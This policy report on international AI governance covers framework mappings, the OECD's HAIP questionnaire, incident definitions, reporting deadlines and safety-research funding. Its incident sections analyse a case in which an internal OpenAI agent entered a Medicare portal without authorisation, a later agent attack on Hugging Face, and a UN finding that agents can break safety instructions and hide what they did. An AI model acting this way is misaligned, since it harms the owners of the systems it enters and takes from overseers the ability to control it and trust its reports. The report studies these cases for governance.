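The least ambitious option is a published mapping, which sets the clauses of two frameworks side by side and marks where they match. G7 members have discussed comparing risk assessment frameworks this way. A few officials could write a mapping in months without a legislative vote, although regulators should confirm that it describes their rules correctly. The OECD Secretariat could maintain it as laws change. California's technology department, for example, must recommend updates to the state's frontier AI law every year, taking international standards into account (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

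A mapping helps a company find its duties but doesn't reduce them. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Goldman (2026) complains on behalf of the software company Salesforce that countries define risk and transparency differently. A mapping would show Salesforce where the definitions differ, but the company would still have to meet each one.

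A shared report template would let a developer write one document for several regulators. The regulators would have to agree on the template's contents and on a confidential annex for sensitive results, and the negotiations might take a year or two. Legislatures might not need to act, because Illinois and New York already let developers publish the required information as part of a larger document, such as the system card that usually accompanies a new model.

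In the chemicals sector, harmonised applications and review reports for pesticides save only about EUR 4 million a year, compared with EUR 314 million from not repeating tests. The balance may be different for AI, because governments currently require more documents than tests. A common template for these documents would also make results easier to compare, even if it saved no money.

Legal acceptance would save the most if governments began to require particular tests, but it is by far the hardest to arrange. Illinois would have to extend its equivalence clause to foreign rules, and the EU would probably have to change its own. An OECD Decision could bind every member that did not abstain, but a US vote for it would not by itself change state law. Governments would also have to pay for inspectors. California's government expected enrolling auditors and handling complaints under a 2025 draft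 of AB 1405 to cost $5–10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

The US government might still favor legal acceptance because American companies could do their testing at home. Other governments might object because this would make them depend even more on American evaluators. Reciprocal inspections would ease that worry if the United States agreed to them.

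Regulators could try acceptance on a small scale first. Two of them might agree to accept each other's raw results for one well-understood type of test, on exact versions of a model, and repeat one test in ten. If the repeated tests gave different results, the regulators would find out before either had written the arrangement into law.

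## Collecting companies' reports on how they manage risk

Regulators cannot yet rely on one another's test results, but they can read what companies publish about their own precautions. The OECD collects these accounts through the HAIP Reporting Framework, a public questionnaire it launched in February 2025 at the G7's request. A HAIP report describes an organisation rather than measuring a particular model, as an evaluation does. It covers who is responsible for risk, how staff test models before release and what they do when something goes wrong.

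### The code of conduct and the questions

The questionnaire follows the eleven actions in the Hiroshima Process code of conduct:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly on what systems can and cannot do.
4. Share information, including about incidents.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
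6. Invest in physical security and cybersecurity.
7. Help users to identify AI-generated content.
8. Do research on reducing risks.
9. Build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code has no minimum levels, so a week of testing and a year of testing could both count as evaluating risks.

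The OECD turned these actions into 39 questions under seven themes for version 1 of the questionnaire. The table is based on the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*.

| Theme | Questions | Actions | Example of what companies describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Testing before a model leaves development |
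| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Protection of unreleased models against theft |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Published results of safety tests |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Sharing of information about incidents |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | Labels or watermarks on AI-generated content |
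| Research and investment | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | Work on safety, security and bias |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Training for the public in using AI |

Of the 39 questions, 24 cover risk identification, risk management and governance, the subjects that matter most to a government worried about dangerous models. Nearly all the questions concern whether or how a company does something, and none requires a test score or the number of incidents in the past year. Some also combine several subjects, which lets a company answer one part at length and skip the others. One question, for example, covers risk metrics, channels for outsiders to report flaws, and rewards for reporting them.

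Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, keeps the themes and the eleven actions but changes the format. Several questions now have tick boxes as well as space for an explanation, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026). Readers can count how many companies claim a practice and then read how each one carries it out. The new version also distinguishes between model developers, companies that build applications on models, and deployers, which use AI systems in their own work or services. Each can concentrate on the questions that fit its role. The OECD added material on AI agents and a link to its catalogue of tools, after testing the changes with organisations from seven countries.

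### Who may report and what the OECD checks

An organisation can submit a report if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI member or another country that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. This seems to rule out Chinese developers such as Z.ai. In January 2026, 13 of the 57 countries in the "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima process, including Kenya, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, also had no eligible organisations, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

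The OECD Secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and under the OECD's rules the Secretariat does not assess or verify their substance. An answer that consists mainly of a working link to the organisation's own website would therefore pass.

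The OECD publishes each report in full and displays the organisation's name and logo on its site. This does not mean the OECD endorses the organisation's practices or certifies that it follows the code, though a customer who sees the logo there may not realise that. The OECD can remove an organisation that gives false information, acts inconsistently with its report or goes more than a year without submitting a new one. It can also request supporting evidence, which it won't publish. The OECD tells companies to leave confidential material out of their reports, so governments will probably find little in them that a company would be unwilling to put on its own website.

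### Which companies have reported

| Date | Participation |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 organisations had reported under version 1 |
| Late November 2025 | 24 |
| Early May 2026 | 25 |
| 28 May 2026 | More than 50 had pledged to report under version 2.0 |
| June to September 2026 | 31 reports under version 2.0 |

Adding the 25 and the 31 would probably count some organisations twice, since at least 14 of the first 24 also pledged to use the new version. The OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, so the total may rise.

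Nine of the first 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, although all three belong to the G7. Bogen and colleagues' list of submissions includes most of the leading American developers, several telecommunications companies and a South Korean preparatory school. When the OECD (2026) relaunched the framework in Paris, under the French presidency of the G7, the organisations listed as making pledges included French ones such as Mistral, Capgemini and the transport operator RATP.

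| Developer | Version 1 report by November 2025 | On the list of pledges for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, 23 pages | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, 10 pages | No |
| Google | Yes, 28 pages | Apparently not |
| Microsoft | Yes, 60 pages | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, 30 pages | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

By the end of September, more than 50 organisations had pledged to submit a report, but only 31 reports had been submitted, so at least 20 organisations had yet to deliver. These totals don't show whether OpenAI or Mistral was among them, but officials can check for either company's report on the OECD's site. A developer that did not pledge can still submit a report at any time.

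### Two companies' answers to one question

In their April 2025 reports, OpenAI and Anthropic both answered a question about whether they measure risk quantitatively or qualitatively, and with what caveats.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives examples of quantitative and qualitative measures but no scores. The quantitative measures include how often OpenAI's systems flag a model's output and how performance differs between demographic groups. The qualitative measures include expert judgement and ethical reviews. OpenAI adds that some risks are hard to quantify, that scores may need rechecking when a model changes, and that a risk acceptable in one product may be too high in another.

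In its report of the same title (2025), Anthropic instead refers readers to other material, including a section called "Risk Identification", for its methods and metrics. Its answer on how it classifies risks also begins with "Please see". The company's online Transparency Hub does cover the subject, listing tests for deception and for ways around a model's safeguards, along with advice from outside experts.

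A government can learn from these answers that both companies say they measure risk, but not whether they measure the same risks, how often a model fails or what result would stop a release. The answers also link to web pages that the companies can revise without submitting a new report, so someone checking in 2027 what Anthropic disclosed in 2025 may find different text.

The two companies' answers are easiest to compare on whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. Both said yes, but a company could truthfully say yes whether it reads a monthly newsletter about accidents or has a team investigating each one.

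Companies could give more specific answers without revealing secrets. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI states that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before its release. Other developers could give the same kinds of figures for their own models, and a journalist or a former tester could dispute them. OpenAI also states that it tests some models in environments that "meet high security standards", a claim that is almost impossible for an outsider to dispute.

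The length of a company's report is a poor guide to how careful the company is. Anthropic's report is among the shortest, but the company has since made the most detailed arrangement of any developer for outside evaluators.

### What researchers learned from the first round

The OECD published its own analysis in September 2025. It covered 20 reports, according to Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) in *How are AI developers managing risks?* Later pages on the OECD's website give the number as 25, which is the total for the whole first round. The figure of 20 must be right, because only 24 organisations had reported by late November.

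Perset and Fialho Esposito summarised the practices in the 20 reports by theme. The large technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and described more advanced evaluations. Developers of the most capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies selling to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Watermarks and similar tools for identifying AI-generated content were still uncommon, and mostly at the trial stage in larger companies. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* also notes that companies engaged less with civil society than with universities and governments.

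A legislator could use these findings to see which practices are already normal and which would be a new burden. The findings are less useful for judging risk, because they record only what companies chose to describe. A company that left out a practice may not follow it, or its staff may not have thought to mention it.

To find out why organisations had taken part, researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mainly Japanese companies along with four American ones, and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a post on the project, lists five audiences that companies had in mind: international bodies, governments, business partners, the public and their own employees. Some wanted to show they were ready for future regulation, and others to reassure customers. Many found the preparation as useful as the published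 report, because it made their legal, technical and management staff agree on who was responsible for what.

Companies writing for such different readers will produce reports that are hard to compare. Many were also unsure whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy. When the researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, several people at the Tokyo meeting objected strongly, arguing that rankings would discourage participation and reward companies for making themselves look good. A simple score could indeed penalise a company for admitting a weakness. But companies also have an interest in avoiding comparison, and every organisation interviewed had already chosen to take part.

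Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports then available, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed developers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework. About half the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels about the subject, so awareness among people who work with AI more generally is probably lower.

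Their reading of the reports confirmed how much the format varied. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about specific models, and one concentrated on its models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones, and they rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Some of the most closely watched developers were vaguer than smaller firms, because they pointed to documents they had already published instead of answering directly. Bogen and colleagues blame some of this on the questions, many of which a company could answer by confirming that it had a policy.

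Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports and are donors to the Brookings Institution, and one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study was published. The study discloses both facts. Its recommendations are favorable to the framework, but its findings on vagueness are critical enough that these ties don't seem to have softened them much. Anyone can check the findings against the published reports.

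### What version 2.0 reveals about agents

Some of the format changes in version 2.0, including tick-boxes and questions for different roles, match what these researchers and the first participants had asked for. The first detailed results concern AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) draws on the 31 reports submitted between June and September.

| Reported practice | Organisations |
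|---|---|
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 |
| Have specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 of 26 |
| Describe how they manage agents' risks over the life of a system | 16 of 26 |
| Assess the whole system, including the agent's tools, data and connections | 8 of 26 |

The last row is probably the most useful to a government. An agent with access to a company's payment system can do far more damage than one without it, so assessing the model alone may miss the main danger. Fewer than a third of the organisations with agents described assessing the whole system. A regulator could reasonably ask the other 18 whether they do.

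These figures are easier to use than anything from the first round, but they cover only companies that chose to report. If careful companies are more willing to report, the share of all companies with specific practices for agents is lower than 20 in 26. The counts also don't show how much each company does, so readers still have to study the written explanations to compare companies' efforts.

### Are voluntary reports worth collecting?

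Defenders of the framework can point first to how little work it requires. The Secretariat makes only simple checks, and a company can submit a report of about ten pages. Companies that already comply with European rules can reuse much of their work. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, OECD, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions concerned matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those had strong or partial alignment. That is about 46% of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58), which is a substantial head start, but more than half had weak alignment or none. Reporting can also take more work for a small company with no policy staff, or for one that has to ask its AI supplier for the answers.

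The overlap also supports the argument that the framework can serve as a base for later rules. Legislators can see which questions companies are able to answer before making any of them compulsory. In Europe, the reports that developers send to the AI Office are not public in the way HAIP reports are, so the two can complement each other. HAIP reports probably add more in Japan and the United Kingdom, which have no specific testing law for frontier models, than in California, which already requires similar disclosures. One danger is that companies will present a HAIP report as a reason not to legislate. The OECD warns that taking part does not mean a company complies with any other framework.

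The evidence that reporting creates a shared vocabulary is weaker so far. All participants answer under the same seven headings, but they often use words such as "safety" and "robustness" differently, so the University of Tokyo researchers proposed a shared glossary. The tick-boxes should help if the OECD defines each one.

Peer pressure has also had mixed results. Five of the largest American developers reported in the first year, a good turnout for a voluntary questionnaire, but Meta and xAI did not. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report. Peer pressure depends on someone being able to tell good reports from poor ones, and many participants resist the comparisons that would make this possible.

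The OECD's decision to recruit smaller firms is harder to judge. It presents this as extending the framework beyond large model developers to the companies that build on their models or use them. Those companies can also cause harm, particularly with agents, and some seem to be considering the risks carefully. One firm with fewer than ten employees reported assessing what each AI tool "could do without human action". But a small firm can't usually tell a government whether the model it uses could help somebody make a chemical weapon. If such firms doubled participation while Anthropic and Google dropped out, the framework would look more successful but be less useful for monitoring frontier risk. The OECD could avoid this confusion by publishing a separate count of frontier developers with a current report.

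It could also give those developers a short annex of factual questions, while keeping the main questionnaire simple for everyone else:

- Which models did you release in the past year?
- Who outside the company tested each one before release, and for how many days?
- What did you change or delay because of a test?
- How many serious incidents did you record, and how many did you report to a government?
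- Which of your answers has an independent auditor checked, and when?

The last question follows a recommendation by Bogen and colleagues. It would let readers distinguish audited claims from unaudited ones without requiring the Secretariat to audit anyone. The question about incidents would be the hardest to answer consistently, because companies could count the same event differently unless governments first agreed on what a serious incident is.

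## Monitoring and reporting AI incidents across borders

A shared reporting system needs an agreed definition of a serious incident, a threshold for mandatory reporting, rules on who reports to whom and how soon, protection for confidential details, an authority that can act, and a way to pass on the lessons. The OECD has supplied definitions and a common reporting form. State, national and EU laws set the deadlines, and each requires reports to go to officials in its own jurisdiction. A company could therefore meet every deadline without telling another country that its AI had caused an incident there.

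### Incidents, hazards and thresholds

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
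- harm to property, communities or the environment

They define four related terms by how severe the harm is and whether it has happened yet.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, including a near miss |
| Serious AI incident | An incident that causes a death, serious harm of another listed kind, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
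| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

Experts and officials deliberated over these definitions for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. The definitions are so broad that a company's financial loss counts as harm to property, and a developer that infringes copyright during training can cause an incident before anyone uses the model. That breadth suits a database, but a regulator that had to investigate every such event would soon fall behind.

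Laws usually require reports only of serious incidents. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide which incidents are serious, so two governments could adopt the same wording and still require reports of different incidents.

Companies also take advantage of badly drawn thresholds. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting requirements, and companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole. The example comes from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* by Wei and Heim (2025) of the American research organisation RAND.

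A high reporting threshold can also exclude incidents that people could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A system limited to serious harm would have missed nearly all of them. Other industries usually deal with this by requiring reports of serious harm and inviting voluntary reports of near misses.

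### The OECD's common form

Once people know what to report, they need to describe incidents in the same way. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for these descriptions. They began with 88 candidates from four sources, including the OECD's product recalls portal and the non-governmental AI Incident Database. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory.

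| Group | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts (9) | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Harm (4) | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
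| People and planet (3) | None | Who suffered; effects on human rights; relevant OECD AI Principles |
| Economic context (4) | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input (1) | None | Link to the training data |
| AI model (3) | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output (2) | None | Task; level of autonomy |
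| Other (3) | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

The date, the country, the system and its developer are all optional in the framework. This is reasonable for a member of the public, who may not know which model powers a chatbot. It is much less useful to a government that wants to warn others, because a valid report could describe a dangerous fault without naming the product. The framework lets whoever runs a reporting channel make more criteria mandatory, and a regulator that collects reports from developers should require these four.

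The form also has no field for when the organisation discovered the incident or when it told anyone. An official would need both dates to check whether a company had met a deadline.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Enough information is public to fill in the main criteria, and asterisks mark the mandatory ones.

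| Criterion | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title* | OpenAI agent gains unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal |
| Description* | An agent researching medical spending for an internal test opened public and non-public files |
| Relation to the AI system* | Direct cause |
| Submitter* | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, or OpenAI |
| Supporting material* | Public statements; documents tabled in parliament |
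| Severity* | Hazard or incident |
| Type of harm* | Economic, if the cost of the response counts |
| Date and country | 18 June 2026 in the United States, 19 June in Australia; Australia |
| System and developer | An internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models; OpenAI |
| Amount of harm | Aggregate health statistics and internal file names seen; no evidence of access to patient records |
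| Action taken | OpenAI notified the agency; the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected platform |

Severity is the hardest entry to complete. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent broke no current law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, although the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. One official could count the cost of the government's response as a financial harm and tick "incident", while another could find none of the four harms and tick "hazard".

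A law that requires reports only of serious harm would probably not have covered this breach. Yet Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI of his government's "extreme concern", which was mostly about what the agent had done and might do elsewhere. A reporting threshold based on behaviour would fit such cases better. A government could, for example, require developers to report any case in which an agent enters another organisation's system without permission, whatever the damage.

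The public account also changed. In September, Marles said the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared to be "entirely normal". According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), documents released in November describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of the three organisations, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Wei and Heim suggest letting companies file a short initial report of a severe incident and amend it as they learn more.

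### How late the warning was

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay between the breach and OpenAI's notice at 84 days. That figure counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the notice. In a single time zone, the delay is 83 days.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
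| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the country's signals intelligence agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
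| 24 September | The public learns of the breach | 97 |

OpenAI attributed the 29 days between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice arrived.

Several laws and codes set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, though none clearly applied to this one.

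| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other serious incidents | The developer learns that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider learns of the incident | The authority in the EU country where it happened |
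| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | The state's emergency office, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | State officials |

If Australia had applied these deadlines to the breach, counting from 12 August, the email would have been 24 days late under a five-day limit and 14 days late under a 15-day limit.

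New York's limit might have allowed the whole delay, although it sounds stricter, because a company could say it had not determined what happened until it finished investigating. If OpenAI had finished on 8 September, an email on 10 September would have been on time. A company has less reason to investigate slowly if the time limit starts when it becomes aware of a problem, provided it can correct its first report later.

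Even a report filed on time might not have reached Australia. It would have gone to Brussels under the EU's code and to Sacramento under California's law. In either case, an official would have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government. Governments could close this gap by requiring developers to notify the country where the incident happened as well as their own regulator.

A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI did not yet know about the Australian government breach. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform used by developers in many countries, and OpenAI discovered the earlier breach only when it then reviewed past agent activity. If it had noticed the breach at once and reported it, Hugging Face and others could have had weeks of warning. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor what agents do, including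 during internal tests.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a time limit that has yet to be set. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. The Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* states that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they support mandatory reporting of incidents involving agents.

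### Who should report, and to whom

Other industries have decades of experience with incident reporting. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven points, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report.

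Governments want incident reports both to learn from mistakes and to punish those responsible. Few systems manage both, because people who expect a fine have less reason to volunteer information. Aviation separates the two by letting pilots and others report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports against the people who sent them. The system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975.

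American railways copied this arrangement, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary model suits AI, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models.

The OECD could take on NASA's role in one respect, because it isn't a regulator. But it can't promise developers that a national regulator won't fine them. Governments would have to write that protection into their own laws before developers had much reason to report incidents to the OECD.

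Mandatory reporting works better for serious harm. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But too many separate requirements also cause problems. US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, and some duplicate one another.

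Users are another source of reports, though few contact a government directly. In a European survey of people who had problems with products, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. A government that relies on its own web form will therefore miss most complaints about AI. It could instead require companies that sell AI services to accept complaints and pass on the serious ones.

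The RAND study covers only American systems and doesn't weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. It is more useful for choosing between designs than for deciding whether to have a system.

### Sharing in confidence, as nuclear regulators do

The OECD already helps run a confidential system for reporting incidents at nuclear power plants. Its Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) operate the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which dates from the early 1980s. When something goes wrong at a plant, the operator informs its national regulator. A national coordinator selects events that could hold lessons for other countries and submits reports on their causes and the corrections made. Participating countries can read the reports in a restricted database and pass the lessons to their own plants. The two agencies also publish less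 detailed summaries periodically.

Confidentiality lets engineers describe mistakes frankly. The national coordinators also keep minor events out of the database. Wei and Heim note that countries generally need a national reporting system before they can join the international one.

AI differs from nuclear power in ways that would make this system harder to copy:

- **National regulators.** Countries with nuclear plants have regulators that can inspect them. Many countries have no equivalent for advanced AI, so the entry rule would exclude them.
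- **Location.** A reactor and its records are in the same country. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the agent's records in the United States and Services Australia had the damaged system, so neither country's coordinator could have written a full report alone.
- **Speed.** An agent that causes trouble in one country can cause the same trouble in another an hour later. A carefully analysed report that arrives after several months would be too late to prevent it.
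- **Competition.** An AI developer that admits a fault may lose customers to a rival. Developers therefore have even more need of confidentiality than nuclear operators do.

The restricted database and public summaries would transfer fairly easily. For incidents that cross a border, the two national coordinators would need to write the report together and have a legal right to the developer's records. They would also need to divide the OECD's 29 criteria by audience, as Canada's industry department proposes for evaluation results. The steps to reproduce a cyberattack should go only to the people who have to fix the weakness it exploits.

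### What news reports can count

Until governments have such a system, the OECD relies mostly on news reports. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses data from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the service groups articles about the same event, so 50 articles about one accident should count as one event. An AI system then picks out the events that look like incidents or hazards and sorts them by country, industry, severity and type of harm.

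In a speech transcribed by Digital Watch, Cormann said that the monthly average of AI incidents rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. According to AIM's OECD page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the higher count does not mean that AI became three and a half times as harmful.

The number of AI incidents can rise while their share of all reported AI events falls. If, hypothetically, the media covered 1,000 AI events a month in 2022 and 5,000 in 2025, incidents could have fallen from 9.2% of the total to about 6.5% even as their number more than tripled. Neither the number nor the share measures how dangerous AI is to use. To measure that, the OECD would need to know how often people used AI systems and how often something went wrong without reaching the news.

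The OECD's *AI Incidents* says that the incidents reported in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of all incidents. Some entries in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) also record opinions about the future. One, entitled "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI", is a prediction, so there is no event for an investigator to examine.

AIM is still useful for seeing which problems are attracting attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes and finds that their shares of coverage are changing. A ministry could use a rise in reports about child safety as a reason to look for better evidence, but a fall would not prove that the problem had gone away.

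The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly, using the 29 criteria. This would capture some incidents that journalists miss, but the count would jump even if harm had not increased. The OECD should therefore publish media reports and direct submissions as separate series.

### Fast warnings and the G7 exercises

AIM could not have warned anyone about the Medicare breach before it reached the news, 97 days after the event. Databases exist to help people learn, but urgent warnings need a separate channel. Nuclear regulators have both a database and a warning channel. A 1986 convention, which governments adopted after the Chernobyl accident, requires a country to notify others promptly if an accident could spread significant radiation across its borders.

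| | Learning database | Warning channel |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent the next incident | Limit the current one |
| Speed | Weeks or months | Hours |
| Content | Checked facts and causes | Early facts, with corrections later |
| Recipients | Regulators, developers and researchers | Named officials on duty |
| Names of companies and models | Often removed | Included |

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox daily but found the email almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, and began to confirm the weakness on Monday. A simple alternative would be for each government to name one office that takes AI warnings at any hour and passes them to the right agency. The US Coast Guard already runs such a service for chemical spills, railway accidents and other emergencies. The OECD could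 keep the list of contacts and test it by messaging each office twice a year.

The office also has to know who can act. Services Australia could repair its own portal, but only OpenAI could stop the agent. A warning about a still-active agent should therefore go to the developer, the developer's home government and the victim at the same time. In September 2026, the United States and China announced their own channel for AI incidents.

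On 15 October 2026, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors meeting in Bangkok agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, in which officials talk through a simulated attack. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*, finance ministries and central banks will take part, and private financial institutions may join some exercises. The authorities will use the results to test their procedures and revise their manuals. The International Monetary Fund had warned that week that an AI-enabled attack on a critical financial service could undermine confidence.

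Finance ministries are a sensible place to start, because banks depend on one another across borders and their regulators already know whom to call. But the announced participants don't include AI developers or safety institutes, which may be the first to know that an agent is out of control. The exercises also won't prepare health ministries or the agencies that run public websites.

One exercise could reuse the facts of the Medicare case. In the scenario, an American developer finds late on a Friday that one of its agents entered an Italian bank's computers eight weeks earlier, and it isn't sure whether the agent is still there. The participants would have to decide whom the developer should call, what it should say before it has all the facts, and who should tell banks in the other six countries. If the exercise shows that participants don't have the right telephone number, the ministries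 can fix that the same week.

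## Funding and sharing safety research

Exercises can prepare officials for an AI agent that breaks into a bank, but making agents less likely to try requires research. The UN's scientific panel on AI studied the July attack on Hugging Face and found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Nobody has a dependable remedy yet. Governments can pool their research on one in several ways, which differ mainly in how much money and control each country gives up.

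| Arrangement | What countries share | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of evidence | Experts' time | Agreeing on what researchers already know | Produces no new research |
| Common agenda | Plans, with separate budgets | Work that many teams can do independently | Nobody has to fill the gaps |
| Joint fund | Grant money | Trying many approaches at once | Disputes over who receives grants |
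| Shared computing and data | Costly equipment or access | Experiments that universities can't afford | Somebody has to ration it |
| Joint laboratory | Staff, a site and control | Long experiments at large scale | Slow to start and hard to change |

### A shared review of the evidence

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a common account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. The first full edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Shorter updates appear between editions, including one on technical safeguards (Bengio, 2025).

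More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An advisory panel with one member each from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD commented on drafts. Under the rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final decision on scope, authors and wording. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

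No government can strike a finding from the International AI Safety Report, as it could from a G7 statement. The 2026 edition came out even though the United States, which had supported the first, declined to back it. But governments can also ignore findings they never approved. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has governments approve its summaries line by line, which is slower but makes the conclusions harder for them to disown.

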